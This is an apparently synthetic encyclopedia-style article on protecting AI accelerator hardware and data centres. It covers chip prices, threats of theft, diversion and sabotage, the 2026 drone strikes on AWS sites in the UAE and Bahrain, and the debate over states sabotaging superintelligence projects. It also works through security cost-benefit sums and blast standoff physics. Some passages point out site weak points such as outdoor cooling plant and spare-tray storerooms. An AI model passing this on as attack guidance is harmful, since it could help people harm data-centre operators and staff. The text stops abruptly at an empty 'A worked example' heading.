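# Physical security of AI accelerator hardware: security zones, standoff distances and counter-drone defences

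## What is being protected, and from what

Physical security for AI accelerator hardware means protecting the chips that train and run AI models, and the machines and buildings that hold them, from theft, smuggling and attack. Most of its methods come from older work, such as guarding warehouses and keeping car bombs away from embassies. The hardware is newer, and its value is unusually concentrated in a few buildings. Companies run the leading AI systems on clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in specialised data centres, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In 2026, military strikes hit data centres in the Gulf.

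### From chip to data hall

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the American company Nvidia is the leading maker. Google designs its own kind, the TPU.

In a large data centre, the accelerators sit in server trays, flat metal drawers that also hold ordinary processors, memory and storage drives. In Lenovo's version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, each compute tray holds four GPUs and two ordinary processors. According to Lenovo's product guide, the tray is 44 cm wide, 77 cm deep and less than 4.5 cm high, and it weighs 29 kg.

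Eighteen of these trays slide into a cabinet 60 cm wide and 2.3 m tall, along with nine switch trays that pass data between the GPUs, six or eight shelves of power supplies, and the coolant pipes. Together they form a rack system, which the maker sells and the owner runs as one machine. Nvidia's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single rack. A spine of 5,000 copper cables, totalling over two miles, runs behind its trays. Reporters saw the spine at work for Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*.

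The data hall is the room that houses the racks, supplies their electricity and removes their heat. A GB300 rack draws 135 kW, and liquid carries away about 90% of the heat. A hall can also be portable. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell seven Vera Rubin racks preassembled in one container, as 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* for the Korean news site iNews24. Such a hall would travel as cargo and have a container's walls. On a prepared site, this could cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days.

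### Prices, scarcity and weight

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre GPUs, so the known figures are sellers' quotes, buyers' orders and bankers' estimates. A single H100, a GPU two generations old, still sells for $27,000 to $40,000, and a card with its successor, the H200, sells for $31,000 to $32,000, according to quotes collected in IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a consultancy's page revised in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 for the newest chip, the Rubin GPU, when large cloud companies buy it in volume inside a rack.

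Prices for whole racks vary more. The firmest evidence on the GB300 is in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) from Data Gravity, an investor's newsletter. Its writers saw recent purchase orders and altered the figures slightly to hide the buyer. Those orders were small and came to just under $5 million a rack. Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest cloud companies pay about $4 million, which would be consistent with a volume discount. Press reports of $6 million to $6.5 million look too high compared with actual orders. For a Vera Rubin rack, Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million. Bernstein estimates $9.1 million because it expects memory to cost more (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*).

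Data Gravity estimates that compute trays make up about 87% of a GB300 rack's value. That works out to roughly $240,000 a tray, or more than $8,000 a kilogram.

Even an operator with enough money cannot replace a lost machine quickly. VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin* reports that systems built on the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, take 8 to 12 weeks to arrive from the major makers, and that buyers of Rubin face a longer queue for an allocation. VRLA Tech sells such machines, so it has some interest in encouraging early orders. Demand is strong. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year before. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of sales in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Older chips have also become more expensive to rent. On one index, an H100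 cost $2.82 an hour in October 2026, up from $2.37 at an earlier reading.

Supply is also growing. Nvidia says it now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, so a hall of 100 racks, worth perhaps $800 million, is about three days of output. The wait to replace a lost hall would depend mainly on the owner's place in the queue, and a government or a very large customer might get a place sooner than a small cloud company.

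Weight matters to a guard as much as price. One person can carry a GPU card and two can carry a 29 kg tray, although Lenovo requires a lift on site before a technician services a tray alone. The rack's empty frame weighs 185 kg, and the compute and switch trays bring that to about 860 kg without power supplies, pipes and cables. The loaded rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes according to RDP's vendor guide, *GB300 NVL72*, and nearly 1.8 tonnes in its shipping crate according to Data Gravity. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*.

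Thieves cannot remove a running rack quickly. They have to disconnect its coolant hoses and power cables, move it with handling equipment through wide enough doors, and load it onto a vehicle. Each step takes time and makes them conspicuous, which gives the rack some protection against theft. Its trays lack that protection, and some trays are not in a rack at all. Lenovo strongly advises customers to keep spare trays on site, at least 2% of the number in use, and sells them individually packaged. For a hall of 100 GB300 racks, 2% is 36 compute trays, worth over $8 million, in boxes in a storeroom, so the storeroom may well need better locks than its size suggests.

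A stolen tray is worth less because a buyer without a matching rack cannot simply switch it on. The tray takes its electricity from a 50-volt bar in the rack and its cooling from the rack's pipes. A thief would find more buyers for a card made for ordinary servers, which does not have this drawback.

### Three harms

Theft for resale is the most familiar threat. The thief needs working hardware and a buyer, and has to cross the site's boundary twice, the second time carrying the hardware. Guards can therefore stop the thief on the way in or on the way out. After the theft, investigators may still be able to trace the hardware by its serial number.

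Diversion means passing chips to a user or country not entitled to them, usually because export law forbids the sale. Theft can be the first step, but diversion often needs no break-in. A reseller, freight agent or employee who already has lawful custody can send the goods on under false paperwork, as in the smuggling cases of recent years. The weight of a rack is then no obstacle, because it can be moved by forklift and lorry under an order that looks genuine. The diverter needs the hardware to stay intact and nobody to check where it went. Records, inspections and control over who may release a shipment protect against this better than fences, which do little.

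A saboteur, who wants to destroy the hardware, has the easiest task of the three. He has to get in, but doesn't have to carry anything out, find a buyer or keep the chips undamaged. Guards must stop him before he reaches the data hall, so a response fast enough to catch a thief at the gate may be much too slow. The likely sponsors also differ. IAPS expects capable states, including China and Russia, to be tempted to sabotage AI systems that an opponent's armed forces, industry or infrastructure depend on.

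A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and is destroyed when it hits. Its operator can attack a site without entering it. Fences, gates and locked doors are designed to stop attackers on the ground and offer no protection against an aircraft. The defence therefore has to depend on detecting the drone early, stopping it, and having a building and a business that can withstand a strike.

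An attacker can also do great harm without touching a chip. A rack that sheds 90% of its heat through liquid cannot keep working for long once the liquid stops, and it cannot work at all without electricity. The transformers, generators, pumps and cooling towers that serve a hall are commonly outdoors or on the roof, where they are more exposed than the racks. An attacker could also target the building management system, the computer system that runs a site's ventilation, power and fire equipment. The British government warns data-centre owners that it is a weak point, since disruption to any of the systems it controls could cause an outage.

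An outage is expensive even when the hardware is undamaged. At the October 2026 rental index of $6.71 an hour for a B300, the 72 GPUs in one GB300 rack earn about $11,600 a day when fully rented, so an outage in a hall of 100 racks loses more than $1.1 million a day in revenue. Each rack also loses value whether it runs or not, by around $95,000 a month if the owner writes it off over five years. Losing the chips themselves is worse, because the owner must buy new ones and wait for them instead of only making a repair. A protection plan ought to count outages and destroyed chips as separate losses, because the measures that prevent one may do little to prevent the other. For example, a stronger wall around the data hall does not protect the pumps outside.

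### Deter, detect, delay, respond, recover

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's advisory body on physical and personnel security, sets out two models for this work in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*. The first is for forcible attack, such as theft or terrorism. Under this model, a site should deter attackers by looking well defended, detect an attack as early as possible, and delay the attackers long enough for someone to intervene before any loss.

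Delay is useless without a response. Delay time is how long the barriers hold an intruder after the first detection, and response time is how long guards or police take to arrive in sufficient strength after the alarm. The defence works if the delay time is longer than the response time. Suppose a fence, a wall and a hall door together hold an intruder for ten minutes, and guards take eight minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards arrive two minutes before the intruder gets through. If the first sensor is on the hall door, which holds for three minutes, they arrive five minutes too late. Adding a sensor to the fence would help, but strengthening the fence would not, because the intruder has already passed it when the alarm is raised.

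The second model is for covert attacks, such as espionage, and consists of barriers, access control and detection. NPSA advises starting the layers as close to the asset as possible, the reverse of the first model. The layers are meant more to detect intruders than to delay them, because a spy who copies something and leaves unnoticed has succeeded, however long it took. NPSA adds that measures close to the asset also help against insiders, so the second model suits diversion better than the first, at least where the diverter is an employee with a valid pass.

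Neither model includes recovery, which means restoring computing power after a successful attack. This omission may be tolerable for a site that only burglars threaten. Where drones or missiles are a real possibility, some attacks will get through, so protection also includes spare parts, replacement pumps and a second site to take over the work. The guidance dates from February 2023 and does not mention drones.

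Data centres need large openings for cooling, so NPSA advises fitting grilles or cages to any vent, duct or wastewater pipe that a person could climb through. Smaller ducts need mesh, because an insider could use them to pass material out of a secure area unchecked. Covers over underground cable chambers should have locks and alarms. The meet-me room, where telecommunications companies connect their networks, counts as part of the perimeter even though it is full of outsiders' equipment.

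NPSA also wants owners to protect information about the building, because attackers who may get only one attempt will study a site first. Design details should stay off public planning websites, and customers should see the security arrangements only under a confidentiality agreement. These measures make surprise attacks on particular weak points harder, but they cannot hide a large building from someone who needs only its location.

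A security zone is an area with one boundary and one rule for who and what may enter or leave. A site usually has several nested zones, with the racks in the innermost. Standoff distance is the distance kept between a possible explosion and the thing being protected.

### Chips and model weights

Much writing on AI data-centre security is about protecting model weights rather than hardware. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. According to IAPS, a leading model's weights take hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour to produce. Because they are stored as a file, a thief can copy them from another continent and leave the original in place. IAPS describes intruders sending the file out through a data centre's main network, through the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines,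 or through hidden channels. The file's size, on the order of terabytes, is one of the defender's few advantages, because such a large transfer is hard to hide.

Bombing and hacking require different defences. Standoff distance can protect chips from a lorry bomb, but it does not stop a hacker from stealing models, which limits on outgoing data can help prevent. A site that lost every chip could still keep its models if it had copies elsewhere.

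A stolen or carelessly discarded compute tray may also expose a model, unless the owner has encrypted or removed the drives. One GB300 tray can hold eight storage drives with a total of 61 terabytes, ample room for a file of the size that IAPS describes. Physical access also allows subtler attacks. A spy can measure the electrical or radio emissions of a running chip to work out its encryption keys, or tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. In both cases the hardware stays in place and keeps working, so counting the trays will not reveal the attack.

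## Choosing which attacks to plan for

A design threat is an attack of specified size and means that a site is designed to withstand. Much of the protection plan depends on it, including the distance to the fence and the number of guards. Planners choose design threats mainly by studying past attacks, and there were few recorded attacks on data centres before 2026. Nobody had used military weapons against a public cloud's buildings before March 2026, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

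### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026, and Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. Two of them, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, also host data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. The zones are meant to fail independently, but all those in a region lie within 100 km of each other (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press, 2026).

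At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" hit a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. The word "objects" comes from an AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS did not name the cause until 3 March, when it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE facilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). RUSI identifies the drones as Shaheds, an Iranian type of one-way attack drone. It also says the strikes came before sunrise, perhaps because AWS gave the time as 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time.

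In Bahrain, a nearby drone strike damaged a third facility. RUSI also dates this strike to 1 March, but AWS first reported trouble there on the morning of 2 March, according to the copy of its status posts in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking company. On 23 March, Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again (TechCentral's *AWS again disrupted by drone attacks in Middle East*, 2026), but it did not confirm any direct damage that time (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026).

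The evidence for the April incidents is more mixed. On 31 March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which operates many of the country's missiles and drones, threatened American technology firms in the region. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of the telecommunications company Batelco at Hamala in Bahrain the next day, and that the site hosts AWS equipment. Bahrain's interior ministry did not name the company or the type of facility. On 2 April, the IRGC claimed to have struck data centres belonging to Amazon in Bahrain and to the American cloud company Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

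Dubai's media office first called the Oracle story "fake news". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reported that the office confirmed a day later that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the façade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, injuring nobody. Both statements are consistent with the defences shooting down a drone or missile near the building, but they do not support Iran's claim to have struck a data centre.

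The evidence for the damage to Amazon is better. By 3 April, Kantrowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Big Technology, had seen an internal Amazon communication that described one zone in Dubai and one in Bahrain as "hard down" for an extended period. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the loss of a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

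The war also damaged a facility belonging to Pure Data Centre Group, a London company that opened a data centre on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi in 2025. By early May, the company had paused planned investments in the region. w.media's *Pure DC doubles down on capacity building and decarbonization efforts* quotes its executive chairman, Gary Wojtaszek, as saying that its sites are "delivering uninterrupted service". Both accounts could be true, since a building can take some damage and stay in service, but Wojtaszek also has an interest in reassuring customers.

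A ceasefire held for part of the spring, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July, the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station. Amazon, the United States and Bahrain did not confirm the claim, and there was no independent evidence for it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the outage was not evidence of a strike. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* later described the missile strike as a fact but offered no new evidence, so the claim should still count as unconfirmed.

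### What failed, and what AWS has repaired

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. An internal document, first seen by Business Insider, gives more detail on one site that took a direct hit. Water there reached 3 to 4 cm, according to JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*. Fourteen racks used for EC2, AWS's server rental service, and five other racks went offline. Cooling failures added to the disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

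At the site hit first, the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire. Backup generators, the usual protection against a power failure, can't help when firefighters need all power to the building shut off.

Nineteen racks is a small number for a data centre. If the other sites lost similarly few, most of the lost service came from damage to buildings, power and cooling, or from the shutdown itself. But the count covers only one site in the first days, and water or smoke can ruin electronics that look intact at first.

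About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly in the region, including rented servers, file storage, databases and the web console through which customers manage their systems. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks, payment companies, delivery apps and business software suffered outages as a result. In the UAE, two of the three zones were badly impaired at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that this defeated the plans of many customers, who had prepared for the loss of one zone by keeping a copy of their systems in another. Customers who could move to another region did better. Careem, a Dubai company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight.

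AWS's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On 2 March, it expected recovery in Bahrain to take "at least a day". The next day, it called recovery across the two regions "prolonged". On 30 April, it said that restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The tracker Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April because the notices ended then, but the region was still unavailable in July.

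On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data or resources held only in the Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone hit on 1 March. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and, in AWS's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). AWS says most customers had already resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data that remained accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

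In the UAE, AWS is still replacing infrastructure in the other two zones, including the one that was operating normally in early March. It has given no completion date. It promises its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

AWS waived the two regions' charges for March, worth an estimated $150 million, and then suspended billing. If charges in the following months would have been similar, the company had forgone close to $1 billion by mid-September, not counting repairs.

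### Whether Iran was aiming at AI

No public evidence shows that the strikes destroyed AI accelerators. AWS has not published a list of lost hardware. The internal document gives a count of EC2 racks, but EC2 includes both ordinary servers and GPU machines, and the surviving description does not distinguish between them. Some accelerators may have burned or got wet, but nobody outside Amazon can say how many.

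The IRGC said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American armed forces. The Iranian news agency Fars wrote that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain facility to learn what part such centres play in enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude models for some intelligence work, as Kahn reported. It is unknown whether any of that work ran at the damaged sites, and AWS did not answer directly when DefenseScoop asked.

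RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centres, because its drones were hitting other targets accurately and data centres are large. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were used for military work. In its view, Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for investment, disrupt ordinary life, and warn companies that serve the American military. For each of these purposes, a well-known American company would be a more attractive target than an obscure one, whatever chips it owned.

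Which attacks an operator should plan for also depends on its customers. RUSI explains that a data centre that does only civilian work has legal protection in war, but one that also serves an armed force can be a lawful target if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can seldom tell from outside whether a data centre does military work. An operator that accepts a military customer should therefore reconsider which attacks it plans for, and perhaps the other customers in the same building should too.

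Days after its general warning to American companies, Iran specifically threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi with backing from OpenAI, Nvidia and others. An Iranian video showed images of the site, captioned with the boast that Google could not hide it. As far as is publicly known, Iran has not carried out the threat, but the UAE announced in September that it was revising its plans for AI data centres.

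### Plots and violence on the ground

The best-documented American plot against a data centre dates from 2021. According to the US Department of Justice, Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, believing he could "kill off about 70% of the internet". Someone who had seen his posts on a militia forum alerted the FBI. In April, Pendley met an FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer, accepted what he thought were bombs, and was arrested minutes later. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

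Pendley misunderstood the internet, which would have survived the loss of the building, but the attack might have killed the people inside. A tip from the public and a police operation stopped him long before he reached a fence. That is the best outcome for a site, but an operator cannot count on it, because an attacker who tells nobody may go undetected until the vehicle arrives.

Data centres have since become a local political issue in the United States. *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026) reported that someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who backed a data-centre development. The gunman probably chose the house because it was much easier to reach than a guarded building. A protection plan that covers only the site would not address such attacks on officials, executives and staff.

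The same article describes increased FBI contact with data-centre owners about physical and digital threats. Salute, which sells security services to data centres, told its reporters of "an incredible uptick" in enquiries, but this is a vendor's account and shows only that owners are worried. A 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, found that more than half of respondents considered human threats, from inside or outside, the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. The survey also measures opinion, and its category of human threats includes both careless employees and bombers.

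In late April, experts told a US House subcommittee that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks on data centres. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* reports similar concern among national security analysts, some of whom expect attacks on computing hubs outside active war zones.

### The argument that states will sabotage AI projects

Some of that expectation comes from the theory that states would sabotage a rival that came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

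They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would have good reason to intervene early. They would also have the means, because a leading AI project depends on large data centres that are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. Intervention could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on the data centres. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

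Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is a poor guide. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack. A state trying to stop an AI research project would have to strike first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, while the project's danger was still uncertain. A rival might well doubt that any state would do this, and a strike could start the war that the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

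Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Chip counts can mislead, because better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips. A state could therefore act too late, or attack a project that posed no special danger. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that critics have not offered a better way to restrain a race.

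The Gulf strikes show that a few drones can put a cloud region out of service for months, which supports the claim that data centres are easy to disrupt. But Iran's stated reasons concerned the American military, and no evidence connects the damaged sites to the training of a leading model. The strikes are therefore little help in judging whether a state would attack to stop an AI project.

The theoretical disagreement may not matter much to someone protecting a site. If Arnold is right that attackers can misjudge a project, a large data centre doing harmless work could be in danger because attackers mistake it for another project. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the danger rises with the importance of the models a site trains, so an operator could face a much more capable enemy just by changing customers. They also advise placing large AI data centres away from cities so that an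 attack would kill fewer civilians. That seems sensible, but police may take longer to reach a remote site during an ordinary burglary.

### From the record to design threats

For each kind of attack, a planner has to estimate how likely it is at this site, how much it would cost, and who could stop it. Planners sometimes neglect the last question. A company can buy a better fence, but it usually cannot buy an air-defence battery, and in most countries it is not allowed to shoot down an aircraft. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, says in a Bloomberg Government article that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

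The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat" that a nuclear power station's own guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The operator does not have to design against an attack by an enemy of the United States, which is a matter for the armed forces. The United States has no equivalent rule for data centres, so their owners largely decide for themselves what to guard against.

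The table below applies these questions to the record. The last column is a judgement for large AI sites and will be wrong for some of them.

| Attack | Evidence | Likely loss | Who can stop it | How to plan for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by burglars or staff | A familiar crime; a single compute tray is worth about $240,000 | Hardware worth thousands to millions of dollars | The operator | Design threat everywhere |
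| Vandalism or shooting at outdoor equipment | Violence over a development in Indianapolis, at an official's home | Repairs and an outage of days or weeks | The operator, then the police | Design threat everywhere |
| Vehicle bomb | The 2021 plot, which the FBI stopped | Lives, and part or all of a building | The police beforehand; barriers and distance on the day | Design threat at large or well-known sites |
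| Covert sabotage by a state | Predicted by IAPS and by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | An outage of weeks or months | The operator, with help from intelligence agencies | Design threat where leading models are trained |
| One-way attack drone | AWS in the UAE and Bahrain | An outage of months and permanent loss of data | Mostly the armed forces | Design threat near a likely war; recovery plan elsewhere |
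| Cruise or ballistic missile | Reported at Batelco in April; claimed by Iran in July | A whole building | The armed forces | Recovery from another site |

A useful design threat is more specific than a row in this table. Instead of "sabotage", it might be "three people on foot, at night, with battery-powered tools and no help from inside, trying to reach the cooling pumps". A designer can then work out how long each barrier would hold, and a guard manager can compare that with the response time. For a drone attack, the operator should specify the type of drone, the number arriving together, the size of the warhead and the minutes of warning. The operator should also record what it has decided not to resist, so that whoever plans backups and insurance knows what they need to cover.

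Any drone scenario should include three details from the Gulf attacks. First, a near miss can damage a site or take it offline. AWS lost a Bahrain zone to a strike close to its building, and debris from an interception hit Oracle's façade. A planner who counts only direct hits will underestimate the risk. Second, backups may fail together, because an attacker can hit two sites 50 km apart on the same day, which a single fire or flood rarely would. Third, repairs took more than a week in both countries.

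Ground attack scenarios should include attacks on the outdoor cooling equipment, so the three people in the example head for the pumps. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, says that losing only some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

### When a measure pays for itself

Once a site has listed its design threats, a simple calculation can help it choose between measures. A measure is worthwhile if its annual cost is less than the annual probability of the attack, multiplied by the loss the attack would cause and the share of that loss the measure would prevent.

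An example site that supplies 100 megawatts to its racks could power about 740 GB300 racks at 135 kW each. The racks would cost roughly $3 billion at Morgan Stanley's estimate for the largest buyers, and would earn about $8.6 million a day at October's rental prices if fully rented. The security costs and percentages that follow are assumptions chosen to show the method.

Suppose first that intruders wreck some of the outdoor cooling plant. A quarter of the racks stop for three weeks, which loses $45 million in rent, and repairs cost another $5 million, for a total of $50 million. A perimeter upgrade with better fencing, sensors and lighting costs $8 million, or $800,000 a year over ten years. Upkeep adds $400,000 a year, bringing the total to $1.2 million a year. If the upgrade would prevent 60% of the loss on average, it would save $30 million per attack. It therefore pays for itself if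 the annual probability of such an attack is above 4%, or one attack in 25 years.

Suppose a one-way attack drone stops half the site for six months. The lost rent is about $780 million, and repairs and destroyed racks add $220 million, for a total loss of $1 billion. A drone sensor with people to watch it costs $1.5 million a year. Used alone, it only warns staff, giving them a few minutes to take shelter and perhaps shut down equipment safely. If that prevents 2% of the financial loss, the sensor saves more than it costs only when the annual probability of such an attack is above 7.5%. The lives it might save could justify it at a lower probability.

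The result changes if the armed forces defend the area and can use the sensor's data. If the earlier warning lets them prevent a further 30% of the expected loss, the sensor is worth its cost when the probability of an attack is at least 0.5%. The 30% excludes losses from drones that they would have shot down without the sensor.

| Annual probability of the attack in question | Saving from perimeter upgrade (cost $1.2 million) | Saving from sensor alone (cost $1.5 million) | Saving from sensor linked to air defence (cost $1.5 million) |
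|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| 1% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $3 million |
| 5% | $1.5 million | $1 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $3 million | $2 million | $30 million |

Intrusions and drone attacks have separate probabilities, so a real site would use a different row for each. A site in a quiet country might face a 5% chance of a serious intrusion and much less than a 0.1% chance of a military drone attack. It should buy the fence but not the sensor, unless it wants one for another purpose, such as detecting small drones that film the site.

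For a site that a war could reach, it helps to estimate the chance of war and the chance that the site would then be hit separately. If war has a 5% chance of breaking out in a given year and the site would then have a 30% chance of being hit, the annual probability is 1.5%, which is enough to justify the linked sensor but not the sensor alone. The 30% is hard to judge. At least four AWS zones in the UAE and Bahrain, out of six or slightly more, lost service within about five weeks of the first strike. An American cloud company in a similar war might therefore need a higher figure, and a local company with no military customers might need a lower one.

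Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the fence would prevent only 30% of the loss, because the intruders have inside help, its threshold doubles to 8%. If the operator also has to pay for equipment to stop drones, at $6 million a year, the threshold for the combined system is 2.5% instead of 0.5%, assuming the law lets the operator use the drone-stopping equipment. Savings against different attacks also add up. In this example, the better fence would help against thieves too, but a 5% annual chance of losing ten trays, worth $2.4 million in total, adds only $72,000 a year to its value. A stronger storeroom might prevent the same theft for less.

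The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million, although the first could bankrupt a small company and the second probably would not. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the operator may not be able to pass that risk to an insurer. The calculation also counts only the operator's own losses, which leaves out the banks and delivery companies that stopped working in March and the customers whose data AWS cannot recover. A government might therefore reasonably want more protection than the operator would choose to buy.

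### What operators spend

The available figures on security budgets come from the industry that sells the equipment. Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a paper for the Security Industry Association, puts physical security at 5% or less of the cost of building a data centre, and sometimes below 1% for major companies that build at scale. An older rule of thumb was 1% to 1.5%. Dunton manages a security firm, the association represents suppliers, and the paper gives no method for the percentages. The range is plausible, but the people arguing that budgets are too small would gain from larger ones.

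The percentages also have an odd base for an AI site, because Dunton's illustrative budget covers land, the building, electrical systems, cooling, fire suppression and fitting out, but not the computers. If a 100-megawatt building costs $1.2 billion, which is also an assumption, 1% is $12 million and 5% is $60 million. The $8 million perimeter upgrade would take two-thirds of the smaller security budget and less than a seventh of the larger. Neither budget would change if the owner replaced cheap servers with $3 billion of accelerators, even though a thief or saboteur would then have far more to gain. Owners would do better to start from the design threats and add up the cost of meeting them.

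Dunton's account of how money is lost is more persuasive than the percentages, because it rests on faults that operators have found on their own sites. Builders copy specifications from older projects, and owners cut security late in construction to save money. Some perimeter systems are still not working when the first data hall opens. Owners then pay for temporary measures and alterations. Cameras and card readers are fairly easy to replace after construction, but it is hard to correct the position of a building that stands too close to the road.

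## Setting standoff distances and vehicle barriers

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) calls for security staff to help choose a site before the owner buys the land. Without their input, the owner risks buying a site that needs expensive additions to meet its security requirements. Standoff depends on the choice of site more than most security measures do, because it takes up land.

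### Why distance protects

An explosion in the open sends out a shock wave, a shell of compressed air that travels faster than sound. As the shell grows, its energy spreads through more air and the pressure falls. The decline is somewhat gentler than the rule given by FEMA (2020), the US disaster agency, in a manual first issued in 2003, which says that pressure falls with the cube of the distance. Under that rule, doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the pressure, and increasing it by half cuts the pressure by 70%. Figures in *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, an older US military handbook, imply that increasing the distance by half cuts the pressure by 59%, from 200 to 83 kilopascals (kPa). Normal air pressure is about 100 kPa.

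The pressure on a wall facing the explosion is higher than these figures, because the blast wave is compressed as it reflects. According to FEMA, the reflected pressure can be almost 13 times the pressure in the open, with the largest multiples close to the charge. The load lasts only thousandths of a second, which favours heavy construction, because a thick concrete wall has barely started to move when the load ends.

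Engineers combine distance and charge size in one number, the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

Scaled distance is Z = R/W^(1/3), where R is the distance in metres and W is the charge in kilograms of TNT equivalent, meaning the mass of TNT that would produce the same blast. Two explosions with the same Z produce roughly the same peak pressure. A charge eight times as large needs twice the distance for the same Z. For example, 100 kg at 20 m and 800 kg at 40 m both give a Z of 4.3.

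### A worked example

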